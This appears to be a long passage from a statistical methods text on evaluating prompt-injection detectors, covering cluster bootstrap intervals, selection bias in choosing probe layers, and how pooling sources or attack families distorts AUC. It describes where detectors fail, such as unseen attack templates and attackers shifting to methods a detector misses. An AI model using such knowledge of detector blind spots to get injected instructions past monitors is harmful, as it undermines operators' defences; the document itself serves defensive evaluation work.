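The cluster bootstrap is unreliable with few clusters, even if they contain many prompts. For an average over equal-sized clusters with normally distributed means, a 95% percentile interval has roughly 85% coverage with five clusters, 90% with ten and 93% with twenty. *GYROval* cites Cameron and Miller for a minimum of about 50 clusters, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, a nominal 5% test has a true error rate of 8% to 12%.

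Standard-error formulas have the same weakness. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated accuracy scores on clustered questions in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and found that neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave correct coverage in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster, but applying it to AUC would also require a model of the scores. Economists often use the wild cluster bootstrap, which *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) recommends for most regressions, but it works only for regression models.

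Having many clusters does not guarantee good coverage either. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) notes that regression intervals can have severely low coverage when one or a few clusters are much larger than the rest. One response, proposed in *Within-Cluster Resampling Methods for Clustered Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Data*, is to draw one prompt from each cluster, compute the AUC, and average over many such draws. This gives every cluster equal weight, so the result may differ from the AUC over all prompts, and the report has to state which one it gives.

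The cluster jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time, tends to be more reliable in regressions with very uneven clusters, according to *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022). It is also a simple check on an AUC. In the five-template example, there are so few templates that the five leave-one-out AUCs are more informative than any interval. Leaving out the hardest template raises the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94, while leaving out any other gives 0.82 to 0.85.

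Perfect separation is also weaker evidence when the attacks are clustered. If 100 attacks come from five templates, there are only five independent attack–benign pairs, and the lower bound for the AUC falls from 0.97 to $0.05^{1/5}$, or 0.55.

### Which unit to resample

What an interval measures depends on the choice of cluster. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested probes for injections on an agent that operates websites. Their test set had 20 recorded browsing sessions (trajectories), each with one injected step and about ten clean ones. They drew 20 trajectories with replacement, kept all the steps in each, and repeated this 1,000 times. For injections in the output of the agent's tools, the AUC was 0.771 with an interval of 0.630 to 0.902.

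That interval accounts for variation between trajectories but not between attack templates. There were five templates, each used in three positions. When Li and colleagues left one combination of template and position out of training and tested on it, the AUC ranged from 0.233 to 1.000 across the 15 combinations. All the attacks came from 80 trajectories, so each combination had at most about five on average, and chance must explain some of this range. Still, the template probably matters more than the trajectory, and five templates are too few to bootstrap.

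In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a text classifier's low confidence in its answer as the score. Each news article had fifteen attacked versions. They resampled whole articles, keeping each article's clean version and all its successful attacks together. For the model Kimi-K3, 426 successful attacks came from 158 articles, and the AUC was 0.87 with an interval of 0.79 to 0.93. If the 426 attacks and an equal number of clean answers had been treated as independent, Hanley and McNeil's formula would have given an interval of 0.85 to 0.89, about a third as wide.

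Clustering sometimes makes little difference to the interval. Lin and colleagues resampled the 51 publications that supplied their surgical photographs, because photographs from one publication share lighting and equipment. Their interval for the AUC was 0.896 to 0.959. Hanley and McNeil's formula, which assumes independent pairs of photographs, gives the same interval to two decimal places. The evaluator can't know whether clustering matters before running the cluster bootstrap, which takes little compute.

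The best unit to resample is the one that would be new if somebody repeated the evaluation. A detector that will face unfamiliar templates needs an interval computed by resampling templates. If it will face only the same templates with new requests, resampling requests is enough.

### What the interval leaves out

Even a well-chosen cluster bootstrap leaves out uncertainty from anything it holds fixed. Li and colleagues say that their intervals measure only variation between test trajectories. The intervals exclude uncertainty from the training split, probe training, the pool of templates, and the choice of diagnostics after the main result was known.

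An analyst can make the interval account for retraining by retraining the detector on every resample. *Imaging-Based Pre-Operative Differentiation of Ovarian Tumours* refitted a statistical model to each of 1,000 resamples of patients. If the detector is flexible enough to memorise its training data, the analyst would also have to score each retrained version on clusters outside the resample, or the AUCs would be too high.

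Uncertainty from the choice of test sources is harder to include in the interval. If all the benign prompts come from one curated collection, resampling them does not measure how the detector would score messages from real users. Resampling also does not measure how it would score attack families missing from the test set. Yao and colleagues used five families, so their intervals apply to new articles attacked with those same five. Treating each family as a cluster would not solve this, because five clusters are too few and nobody draws attack families at random from a complete list.

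### Picking the best score on the test data

A probe can read any of a model's layers, often at several positions in the prompt, and the analyst can treat either high or low values as suspicious. Anyone who tries all these options on the test set and reports the highest AUC will overstate the separation, even if none of the scores can distinguish attack prompts from benign ones.

For a useless score tested on 50 attacks and 50 benign prompts, all independent, AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.058. The expected best AUC of $K$ independent useless scores is about 0.5 plus 0.058 times the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal values, which is 2.51 for $K = 100$. If the analyst also chooses, for each score, whether high or low values indicate an attack, the expected largest absolute value, 2.75, replaces 2.51.

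| Useless scores tried | Best AUC, direction fixed, 50 per class | Best AUC, direction chosen, 50 per class | Best AUC, direction chosen, 500 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The usual interval does not correct for picking the best of many scores, because it treats the winning score as the only one tried. For an AUC of 0.66 with 50 prompts per class, it runs from about 0.55 to 0.77, which excludes 0.5. Neighbouring layers produce similar scores, so 100 real candidates inflate the AUC less than 100 independent ones would. Clustering prompts by template increases the inflation. With 100 attacks from five templates, a within-template correlation of 0.5 and 1,000 independent benign prompts, the AUC of a useless score has a standard error of about 0.094, and the best of 100 such AUCs would average roughly 0.75.

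The remedy is to choose the layer, score and direction on separate development data, fix them, and then compute the AUC once on the test set. If the chosen score doesn't separate attack prompts from benign ones, its test AUC will then average 0.5. Each cluster has to be entirely in the development data or entirely in the test data, because a score that happens to suit one template would otherwise get a high AUC on both.

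Yao and colleagues chose between two scores in this way, then redrew the split of articles 200 times to see how stable the choice was. The choice never changed for two of the five systems, but for another it matched the original in only 14% of the redraws. The two scores had nearly equal AUCs on that system, so choosing the wrong one would have made little difference.

In *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, Ramachandra and Li (2026) used the same approach to detect passport photographs that blend two faces. They ranked 50 instructions for a vision-language model on photographs of ten people and chose the best one before testing it on photographs of other people. The chosen instruction missed 19% of the blended photographs, while one written by hand missed 70%. The 95% interval for the difference, computed by resampling people, was 43 to 58 percentage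 points. Ten people may be too few to find the best of 50 instructions, but the test result is still a fair estimate of how well the chosen one performs.

If there is too little data to set some aside, cross-validation can replace a fixed split. Lin and colleagues had fitted their score's weights by maximising the same separation they reported, so they refitted the weights in five folds to measure how much this had inflated the result. They also ran a version that kept each publication within a single fold. Neither check covers calibrating and grouping the measurements, which they had already done on the full set of matched pairs.

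## What pooling subgroups does to AUC

A confidence interval shows how precisely a test set measures an AUC, but not whether that AUC reflects how well the score works within each subgroup. A pooled AUC is computed over a test set that merges subgroups, such as several sources, languages or attack families. It can be high even if the score is useless within every subgroup, or low even if the score perfectly separates attacks from benign prompts within each one.

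### Within-group and cross-group pairs

Merging subgroups creates new attack–benign pairs, in which the attack comes from one subgroup and the benign prompt from another. Suppose subgroup $g$ supplies $m_g$ of the $m$ attacks and $n_g$ of the $n$ benign prompts. Let $\text{AUC}_{gh}$ be the share of pairs the attack wins, with ties counting half, when the attack comes from subgroup $g$ and the benign prompt from subgroup $h$. This is a within-group AUC if $g = h$ and a cross-group AUC otherwise. There are $m_g n_h$ such pairs, so adding up the wins and dividing by $mn$ gives

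$$\text{AUC} = \sum_g \sum_h \frac{m_g n_h}{mn}\,\text{AUC}_{gh}.$$

The pooled AUC is therefore the average of all within-group and cross-group AUCs, each weighted by its number of pairs. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proved this identity and introduced the cross-group AUC, which they call xAUC. The weights add up to 1 and delta is 2 × AUC − 1, so the pooled delta is the average of the within-group and cross-group deltas, with the same weights. Any program that computes AUC can compute a cross-group AUC from the attacks of one subgroup and the benign prompts of another.

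Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, give an example with six invented scores. If the positive items are attacks and the negative items are benign prompts, the AUCs are:

| | Benign prompt of group 1 (0.4) | Benign prompts of group 2 (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of group 1 (0.9, 0.8) | 1.0 from 2 pairs | 1.0 from 4 pairs |
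| Attack of group 2 (0.6) | 1.0 from 1 pair | 0.5 from 2 pairs |

The score ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, so the pooled AUC is 0.89, although the score does no better than chance inside group 2. The mean of the two within-group AUCs is 0.75. It differs from the pooled AUC because it leaves out the five cross-group pairs.

The pooled AUC is an average, so it lies between the lowest and highest entries in such a table. It can equal 1 only if every entry is 1, as *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) points out for two groups of patients. Any other value could come from many different tables.

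When there are many subgroups, most pairs are cross-group. With $K$ equally large subgroups, each half attacks and half benign prompts, only $1/K$ of the pairs are within-group, so with ten subgroups 90% are cross-group. The cross-group share is even higher when most subgroups contain mainly one class. In Fomin's merged benchmark, it is about 98%.

Kallus and Zhou's main example shows that within-group AUCs alone can also mislead. They trained a model on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, to give higher scores to people who would not reoffend. The within-group AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, which suggests the model worked about equally well for both. But Black defendants who did not reoffend outscored white defendants who committed a violent offence in only 60.4% of pairs, while white defendants who did not reoffend outscored Black defendants who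 committed a violent offence in 81.3%.

Other averages that Kallus and Zhou report imply a pooled AUC of about 0.73, so neither the pooled nor the within-group figures show the disparity. A detector could have the same problem if, for example, it gave higher scores to all prompts in one language, because benign prompts in that language would then often outscore attacks in other languages.

### A useless score with an AUC of 0.90

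Suppose source A supplies 90 attacks and 10 benign prompts, and source B supplies 10 attacks and 90 benign prompts. The score is random within each source, but every prompt from A scores higher than every prompt from B.

| Attack from | Benign prompt from | Pairs | AUC | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 900 | 0.5 | 450 |
| A | B | 8,100 | 1.0 | 8,100 |
| B | A | 100 | 0.0 | 0 |
| B | B | 900 | 0.5 | 450 |
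| All | All | 10,000 | 0.90 | 9,000 |

The pooled AUC is 0.90 and delta is 0.80 only because the score identifies the source. Within each source, it carries no information about which prompts are attacks.

The size of the inflation depends on how unevenly the two classes are spread over the sources. If a share $a$ of the attacks and a share $b$ of the benign prompts come from the higher-scoring source, and the score is random within each source, then

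$$\text{AUC} = \frac12 + \frac{a-b}{2}, \qquad \delta = a - b.$$

This is the AUC of a yes-or-no detector that flags everything from source A, because its TPR is $a$ and its FPR is $b$. If each source had supplied the same share of both classes, the AUC would have been 0.5. Inflation of this kind needs a difference in score levels between the sources as well as a difference in the mix of labels. Differences in level are common, since sources vary in length, language and formatting. (The same features can also mislead a score inside a single source.)

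Statisticians call this kind of discrepancy Simpson's paradox, where a relationship in merged data disappears or reverses within each part. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives a synthetic example with points scattered over a square. Horizontal position predicts point density with an AUC of 0.73 over the whole square, but with AUCs of only 0.47 and 0.50 inside the square's two subregions. The apparent predictive power comes entirely from the difference between the subregions.

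A bootstrap interval doesn't reveal the problem, because the bootstrap resamples the same 200 prompts. In nearly every resample, about 90% of the attacks come from A and about 90% of the benign prompts come from B, so the AUC stays close to 0.90. The 95% interval is roughly 0.85 to 0.95, and with ten times as many prompts from the same two sources it would narrow to about 0.885 to 0.915. The interval only estimates how much the AUC would vary across new samples with these proportions, so it can't show that the AUC would fall to 0.5 if the attacks and benign prompts had the same mix of A and B.

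If we resampled whole sources, half of the draws would pick the same source twice and give an AUC of 0.5, and the other half would pick both sources and give 0.90. Two clusters are far too few for a valid interval, but such a wide range would at least prompt the analyst to look at each source.

The result of a permutation test also depends on how the analyst shuffles the labels. Shuffling them across all 200 prompts breaks the link between label and source, so the shuffled AUCs centre on 0.5 and the p-value is tiny. Shuffling them only within each source keeps 90 attacks in A and 10 in B, so the shuffled AUCs centre on 0.90 and the real AUC looks like a typical chance result.

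The within-group AUCs show the problem most directly, but this test set measures them imprecisely because each is based on only ten prompts from one of the two classes. For an uninformative score, the standard error is $\sqrt{101/(12 \times 900)}$, or about 0.10, so a within-group AUC anywhere from 0.31 to 0.69 would be unsurprising. Despite its 10,000 pairs, the test set can hardly distinguish a useless detector from a moderately good one.

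### Perfect separation with an AUC of 0.625

Differences in score level between subgroups can also hide separation within them. Suppose a test set has four equally large subgroups, each half attacks and half benign prompts. Within each subgroup, every attack scores higher than every benign prompt. But every prompt in the second subgroup also scores higher than every prompt in the first, and so on up to the fourth.

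With $K$ such subgroups, $1/K$ of the pairs are within-group pairs, and the attack wins all of them. In a cross-group pair, the prompt from the higher subgroup wins whatever its label. The attack is the higher one in half of these pairs, so the pooled AUC is

$$\frac1K \times 1 + \left(1 - \frac1K\right) \times \frac12 = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2K}.$$

For four subgroups this is 0.625. It is 0.75 for two subgroups and 0.55 for ten, and delta is simply $1/K$.

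Log perplexity might behave somewhat like this across languages. A language model trained mostly on English could assign low probability to all text in a rarer language, so that an ordinary request in that language scores higher than an English request with gibberish attached. Within each language, requests with gibberish attached would still score higher than ordinary ones.

The low pooled AUC correctly reflects what a single threshold can do here. A threshold just low enough to catch every attack also flags every benign prompt in the top three of the four subgroups, for an FPR of 75%. A threshold just high enough to flag no benign prompts catches only the attacks in the top subgroup, for a TPR of 25%. With a separate threshold for each subgroup, the same detector catches every attack with no false alarms.

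The pooled AUC also depends on the sizes of the subgroups. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, show that if subgroup $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the prompts, the pooled AUC of this score is

$$\frac12 + \frac12\sum_g q_g^2.$$

If one of the four subgroups grows from 25% of the prompts to 70%, and the others shrink to 10% each, the AUC rises from 0.625 to 0.76. The detector hasn't changed, and it still ranks the prompts in each subgroup perfectly.

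Medical studies that combine patients from several hospitals face both problems. Janes, Longton and Pepe illustrate them with a test whose typical values differ between two centres. In their example, the pooled ROC curve overstates the test's accuracy at each centre when the proportion of sick patients also differs between the centres, and understates it when the proportion is the same. They conclude that an analysis should adjust for any variable that affects the test's values among healthy patients. For a detector, that means any variable that affects the scores of benign prompts.

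The direction of the error also depends on which source has the higher scores. The next table assumes two sources with the same within-group AUC and score ranges that don't overlap.

| Share of attacks and of benign prompts from the higher-scoring source | Within-group AUC 0.5 | Within-group AUC 0.8 | Within-group AUC 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of attacks, 10% of benign prompts | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
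| 50% of each | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 10% of attacks, 90% of benign prompts | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

A useless score on the first mixture has a higher pooled AUC than a perfect score on either of the others. The bottom row also shows that pooled AUC can fall far below 0.5 even when the score is oriented correctly and ranks prompts perfectly within each source, if most of the benign prompts come from the source with higher scores. Reversing the score would then raise the AUC from 0.19 to 0.81 but put every within-source pair in the wrong order.

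### Several attack families and one benign set

Many evaluations compare several attack families with a single set of benign prompts. There are then no separate benign groups, and the weights in the decomposition reduce to each family's share of the attacks:

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_f \frac{m_f}{m}\,\text{AUC}_f.$$

Pooling attack families against a shared set of benign prompts is the safest kind of pooling. The pooled AUC lies between the lowest and highest family AUCs, so it can't be high if the score fails on every family. If one detector has a higher AUC than another on every family, it also has a higher pooled AUC on the same prompts.

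The average can still be high when the detector fails on one family. Suppose 900 attacks belong to a family with an AUC of 0.98 and 100 to a family with an AUC of 0.55. The pooled AUC is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.937, even though the detector barely outperforms chance on a tenth of the attacks. With 500 attacks from each family, the pooled AUC would be 0.765.

These weights usually reflect how many examples of each family somebody happened to collect, which makes pooled AUCs from different papers hard to compare. Suppose a second detector is slightly worse on both families, with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.50. If its developers test it on the 90:10 mix, they will report 0.905. If the developers of the better detector use equal numbers of each family, they will report 0.765, and their detector will look much worse. Using the same benign set prevents this reversal only if both detectors are also tested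 on the same mix of attacks.

The same arithmetic applies when one attack set is compared with several kinds of benign prompt. If a score has an AUC of 0.99 against 900 ordinary requests and 0.60 against 100 hard benign prompts, its pooled AUC is 0.951. Adding more ordinary requests would bring it closer to 0.99. The paper on spatial data gives a real example of AUC falling when easy comparisons are removed. Distance to the nearest geological fault had an AUC of 0.89 over a whole rectangle of land, but 0.79 in the part within 20 km of a fault.

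The mix of subgroups can also change over time while the score stays fixed. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) describes this for verifiers, programs that check a model's answers during training. A verifier may check only one of several conditions a correct answer must meet. As the model learns to meet that condition, a growing share of its remaining failures involve conditions the verifier doesn't check.

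Suppose the verifier gives 1 to answers that meet its condition and 0 to the rest. A correct answer scores higher than an answer that fails this condition and ties with one that fails only for other reasons. If failures on this condition fall from 80% of all failures to 20%, the AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.60, even though the verifier still checks its condition without error. A detector's AUC could fall in the same way if attackers stopped using the methods it catches and kept using the others.

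### Comparing two scores on a mixture

When the benign prompts also come from several groups, one detector can have a higher AUC than another in every group but a lower AUC on the pooled prompts, even if both score the same prompts. Suppose detectors X and Y score two groups of prompts, each half attacks and half benign.

| Detector | Within-group AUC, both groups | Mean of the two cross-group AUCs | Pooled AUC, equal groups |
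|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Y | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

X ranks prompts better than Y within each group, but it scores one group higher overall, so one of its cross-group AUCs is about 1 and the other is about 0.30. Y scores both groups at the same level. In an equal mixture of the two groups, half the pairs are cross-group, and Y's advantage on those pairs outweighs X's advantage within the groups.

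In general, let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be X's lead over Y in the two within-group AUCs, and let $c$ be its mean lead in the two cross-group AUCs, which is negative if Y is ahead. If the first group makes up a share $q$ of the prompts, X's lead in pooled AUC is

$$q^2 g_1 + (1-q)^2 g_2 + 2q(1-q)\,c.$$

If X wins in both groups, this lead is negative for some mixture exactly when $c$ is below $-\sqrt{g_1 g_2}$. In the example, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are both 0.10 and $c$ is −0.20, so the ranking can reverse. X has the higher pooled AUC only if one group supplies more than about 79% of the prompts.

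Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that checking every pair of groups isn't always enough either. In their three-group example, one score separates the classes perfectly within each group but puts the groups on different levels. Its AUC is at least 0.75 on any mixture of two groups, but 0.667 on an equal mixture of all three. The other score has an AUC of 0.708 on every mixture, so its AUC is lower in every group and on every mixture of two, but higher on the equal mixture of all three.

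To see whether such reversals occur in real data, they reanalysed published results for 11,019 answers by the language model Stable LM 2 12B. The answers came from four tasks: exam questions (MMLU), questions about a passage (CoQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA). The data cover 35 uncertainty scores, which are meant to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, giving 595 pairs of scores to compare. They include no attack prompts.

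They split the answers into two halves, used the first to choose the expected winner of each pair of scores, and tested that choice on the second. In 239 of the 595 pairs, the expected winner had the higher AUC in all four tasks on the second half. In 66 of those 239 pairs (28%), some mixture of the tasks still gave the other score the higher pooled AUC.

One of these pairs compares the probability the model assigned to its whole answer with a measure of contradiction among several sampled answers. Answer probability had the higher AUC by at least 0.014 in each of the four tasks and by 0.080 on an equal mixture of them. On a mixture of half mathematics and half trivia, its AUC was lower by 0.079.

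The count of 66 depends partly on how the published data define a wrong answer. For CoQA, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly. A more tolerant rule changed the labels of 676 of the 2,000 answers. Movahhedrad and colleagues checked whether 62 reversals found in the first half of the data also appeared in the second half, using the same mixtures. With the original labels, 55 of them persisted, but only 13 persisted under all three definitions they tried. The reversal for answer probability was among those that persisted. The largest reversal they showed, a deficit of 0.123, became a lead of more than 0.20 under both alternative definitions.

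They then replaced each score with its rank among the scores for the same task, so that every task had nearly the same distribution of scores. This does not change the order of scores within each task, so every within-task AUC stays the same. All 66 reversals disappeared, which shows that differences in score level between tasks had caused them. The choice of score still depended on the mixture in 347 of the 595 pairs, down from 422, because many scores were better on some tasks and worse on others.

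If the distributions match exactly, the pooled AUC depends only on the within-group AUCs and the mix:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac12 + \frac{\sum_g q_g\,\pi_g(1-\pi_g)\left(\text{AUC}_g - \frac12\right)}{p(1-p)}.$$

Here $\pi_g$ is the share of prompts in group $g$ that are attacks, and $p$ is that share in the whole test set. The formula contains no cross-group AUC, so a score that outperforms another in every group also outperforms it on every mixture of the groups.

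By the formula, alignment lowers the useless score's pooled AUC in the earlier two-source table from 0.90 to 0.50, as it should. For the score that separates the classes perfectly within each group, alignment raises the pooled AUC from 0.75 to 1 when each source supplies half of each class, but lowers it from 0.99 to 0.68 when 90% of attacks come from the higher-scoring source. The drop occurs because alignment gives both sources the same score distribution, although one contains nine times as many attacks as the other. Movahhedrad and colleagues warn that this can discard useful information about which groups are riskier. To align scores in deployment, a detector would also need to know each new prompt's group.

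Reversals were rarer in the second dataset, where four scores were used to detect an image classifier's errors on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures. With the corruptions divided into four broad families, 15 of 18 comparisons had a score that won in every family on the first part of the data, and all 15 winners also won on every mixture in the test part. With 15 separate corruption types, there were 14 such winners, of which ten won on every mixture, one lost on at least one mixture, and three remained undecided. All four scores are computed from the same outputs of one classifier, so their levels probably shift together from one kind of picture to another. Perplexity and a trained classifier don't share outputs in this way, so a comparison between them is more like the language-model data.

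### When the pooled AUC is the right figure

A pooled AUC is the right summary of ranking if all traffic will share a single threshold and the test set has the same mix of prompts as that traffic.

If all languages share a single threshold, misranked cross-group pairs lead to real errors. When a benign French prompt scores higher than an English attack, any threshold low enough to catch the attack also flags the French prompt. If each language has its own threshold, that comparison has no practical consequence, and within-group AUCs or their average are more relevant.

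The attacks in the test set should be divided among the subgroups in the same proportions as real attacks, and the benign prompts in the same proportions as real benign prompts. The overall ratio of attacks to benign prompts doesn't have to match the real one, because AUC doesn't depend on it.

When both conditions hold, even the useless score's AUC of 0.90 is accurate. Suppose source A is web pages that an assistant reads, source B is messages that users type, and real attacks and benign prompts are split between them in the same proportions as in the test set. The score would then rank attacks above benign prompts in 90% of pairs, but only by identifying the channel, which the operator already knows. It couldn't pick out the attacks among the web pages.

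An operator can estimate the benign mixture from logs if few attacks are hidden among them. The attack mixture is harder to predict because attackers choose it and can change it. In the example with two attack families, the pooled AUC falls from 0.937 to 0.808 if the harder family grows from 10% to 40% of attacks.

If two detectors are chosen between on pooled AUC, it helps to know how far the mixture can shift before their ranking changes. Movahhedrad and colleagues computed this for answer probability and its rival, starting from an equal mixture of the four tasks. Moving 13% of the total weight between tasks was enough to put the rival ahead by 0.01 on the first half of the data, and 17% was enough on the second half.

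An evaluator who can't predict the mixture of subgroups can still bound the pooled AUC using the table of within-group and cross-group AUCs. If each subgroup's score distributions stay the same, the pooled AUC on any mixture lies between the table's lowest and highest entries. For the COMPAS model, that range is 0.604 to 0.813.

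## Reporting separation by subgroup

A full table of within-group and cross-group AUCs contains everything that a pooled AUC averages over, but with ten subgroups it has 100 entries. Evaluators usually need a shorter summary, and the right one depends on what they want to know.

To find which attacks a score misses, an evaluator can compute a separate AUC for each attack family against the same benign prompts. Each threshold then has the same FPR for every family, so a low AUC for one family points to its attacks rather than the benign prompts. Shire and Kim built a test set this way, aiming for 200 attacks in each of six subtypes against 1,200 benign prompts. After they removed duplicates, two subtypes fell short, leaving 1,097 attacks in total. Their strongest detector, DeBERTa-v3-FT, caught at least 95.8% of the attacks in every subtype.

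This comparison is harder to interpret when attack families differ in source as well as method. If one family is in German and the benign prompts are in English, that family's AUC partly measures how the score responds to German. A within-source AUC, computed only on prompts from one source, avoids this but needs both attack and benign prompts from that source.

Within-source AUCs can be averaged in several ways, and the results can differ a lot. Suppose three sources have these figures:

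| Source | Attacks | Benign prompts | Within-source AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 100 | 900 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0.60 |

The plain (macro) average, which weights each source equally, is 0.78. Weighting by the number of pairs gives 0.88, the chance that the score correctly ranks a random attack-benign pair from the same source. Weighting by the number of attacks gives 0.90, the chance that a random attack outscores a random benign prompt from its own source. None of the three averages shows how weak the score is on source 3, so the report should also give the AUC for each source.

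### The covariate-adjusted AUC

The attack-weighted average is the area under a curve proposed by Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*. A covariate here is any variable, such as a patient's age or a prompt's source, that may affect the score. To draw the curve, the analyst picks an FPR, sets a separate threshold in each group to give that FPR, and plots the share of all attacks that score above their own group's threshold. The area is

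$$\text{AUC}_{\text{adj}} = \sum_g \frac{m_g}{m}\,\text{AUC}_{gg},$$

where $m_g$ is the number of attacks in group $g$ and $m$ is the total number of attacks. The simplest way to compute it is to find, for each attack, the share of benign prompts in its own group that it outscores, then average these shares.

This adjustment compares attacks only with benign prompts, unlike the alignment described earlier, which could lower the AUC of a score that separates perfectly within each group. The covariate-adjusted AUC is therefore 1 for such a score and 0.5 for a score that is useless within each group, whatever the mixture.

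Janes and Pepe's example is prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker for prostate cancer. Cancer patients tend to be older than healthy men, and older men tend to have higher PSA, so some of the separation in the pooled ROC curve comes from age. Using one threshold for all ages also produces many more false positives among older men.

Matching means collecting benign prompts from the same sources as the attacks, in the same proportions. Janes and Pepe warn that matching does not replace the adjustment, because the unadjusted curve is then too low, as it was in the earlier examples with equally represented sources.

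A score with a high adjusted AUC separates attacks from benign prompts well within each source, but it can still add little to what the operator already knows. If nearly all prompts from one source are attacks and nearly all from another are benign, the source alone identifies most attacks.

Averages of within-group AUCs also do not show whether one threshold works for all groups. The earlier score separated four subgroups perfectly but at different levels, so every such average is 1, although no single threshold works well. An adjusted AUC describes a system with a separate threshold for each group. An operator can usually set thresholds by language or channel, but not by attack family, because nobody knows a new prompt's family before deciding whether it is an attack.

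### Checking whether one threshold can serve every group

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, wanted to know whether detectors of toxic comments gave higher scores to comments that mention particular identity groups. They compare each subgroup with the rest of the data, which they call the background, using three AUCs. In the terms used for prompts, these are:

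- **Subgroup AUC:** the subgroup's attacks against its own benign prompts.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative): the background's attacks against the subgroup's benign prompts. A low value warns of false alarms in the subgroup.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive): the subgroup's attacks against the background's benign prompts. A low value warns of missed attacks in the subgroup.

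Suppose background benign scores are normal with mean 0, background attack scores are normal with mean 2, and all standard deviations are 1. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of background benign prompts and catches 64% of background attacks. The table shows results for three possible subgroups at the same threshold.

| Subgroup's mean scores (benign, attack) | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | FPR | TPR |
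|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 (shifted up) | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 26% | 91% |
| −1, 1 (shifted down) | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.4% | 26% |
| 0.5, 1.5 (squeezed together) | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 13% | 44% |

The subgroup AUC is the same in the first two rows, although the first subgroup has five times the background's false-positive rate and most attacks in the second are missed. The BPSN and BNSP AUCs distinguish the two subgroups. These are cross-group AUCs that merge all the other groups into one background, so each subgroup needs only three figures, but they can change when the mix of prompts in the background changes.

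A small shift in a subgroup's scores can leave all three AUCs at 1 if the classes are far apart. To detect it, Borkan and colleagues also compare the subgroup's attacks with background attacks, and its benign prompts with background benign prompts. Their average equality gap for attacks is the chance that a subgroup attack scores higher than a background attack, minus 0.5, so zero means that neither group tends to score higher. The gap is 0.26 in the first row of the table. In another of their simulated cases, the subgroup's scores had the same means as the background's but were more spread out, and the classes did not overlap. None of their measures detected that difference, so the score histograms are still worth inspecting.

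Someone who needs one number for many subgroups can use a mean that gives more weight to low values. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) credits one such measure to a Kaggle competition run by Google's Conversation AI team, and *HateXplain* (2020), a hate-speech benchmark, applies it to ten communities. For $N$ subgroups with AUCs $A_s$, it is the power mean

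$$M_p = \left(\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{N} A_s^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ the power mean is the plain average, and as $p$ becomes more negative it approaches the lowest AUC. For within-source AUCs of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, the plain average is 0.78, but $p = -5$ gives 0.71. The choice of $p$ is a judgement about how much a weak subgroup should matter, so a report should state the value used.

### A benchmark dominated by one source

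*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on 47,611 prompts from four benchmarks. The table gives the number of prompts in each class and the Brier scores of two detectors, Jev and Prompt Guard 2. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of an attack and the label (1 or 0), so lower is better. Jev is a commercial model designed to output usable probabilities. Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier whose probabilities the researchers recalibrated on separate data.

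| Source | Attacks | Benign prompts | Brier score, Jev | Brier score, Prompt Guard 2 (86M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 36,075 | 53 | 0.530 | 0.512 |
| PIDS-Bench | 5,380 | 5,488 | 0.162 | 0.214 |
| TensorTrust | 526 | 0 | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| NotInject | 0 | 89 | 0.009 | 0.098 |
| Pooled | 41,981 | 5,630 | 0.440 | 0.439 |

Attacks make up 88.2% of the prompts. That share doesn't directly affect AUC, but it affects the area under the precision–recall curve, which would be about 0.88 even for a useless score. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 reached 0.908 on that measure, which looks much better than its AUC of 0.714.

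The pooled AUCs were 0.897 for GPT-5.5 acting as a judge, 0.871 for Jev, and 0.757 and 0.714 for the larger and smaller versions of Prompt Guard 2. About 84% of the attack–benign pairs compare a BIPIA attack with a PIDS-Bench benign prompt, and only 13% take both prompts from the same source. The pooled AUCs therefore mostly measure how well each detector ranks BIPIA attacks above PIDS-Bench benign prompts. Jev's AUC could be 0.15 higher than the judge's within PIDS-Bench and its pooled AUC still lower, if the judge's AUC were about 0.05 higher on the other pairs.

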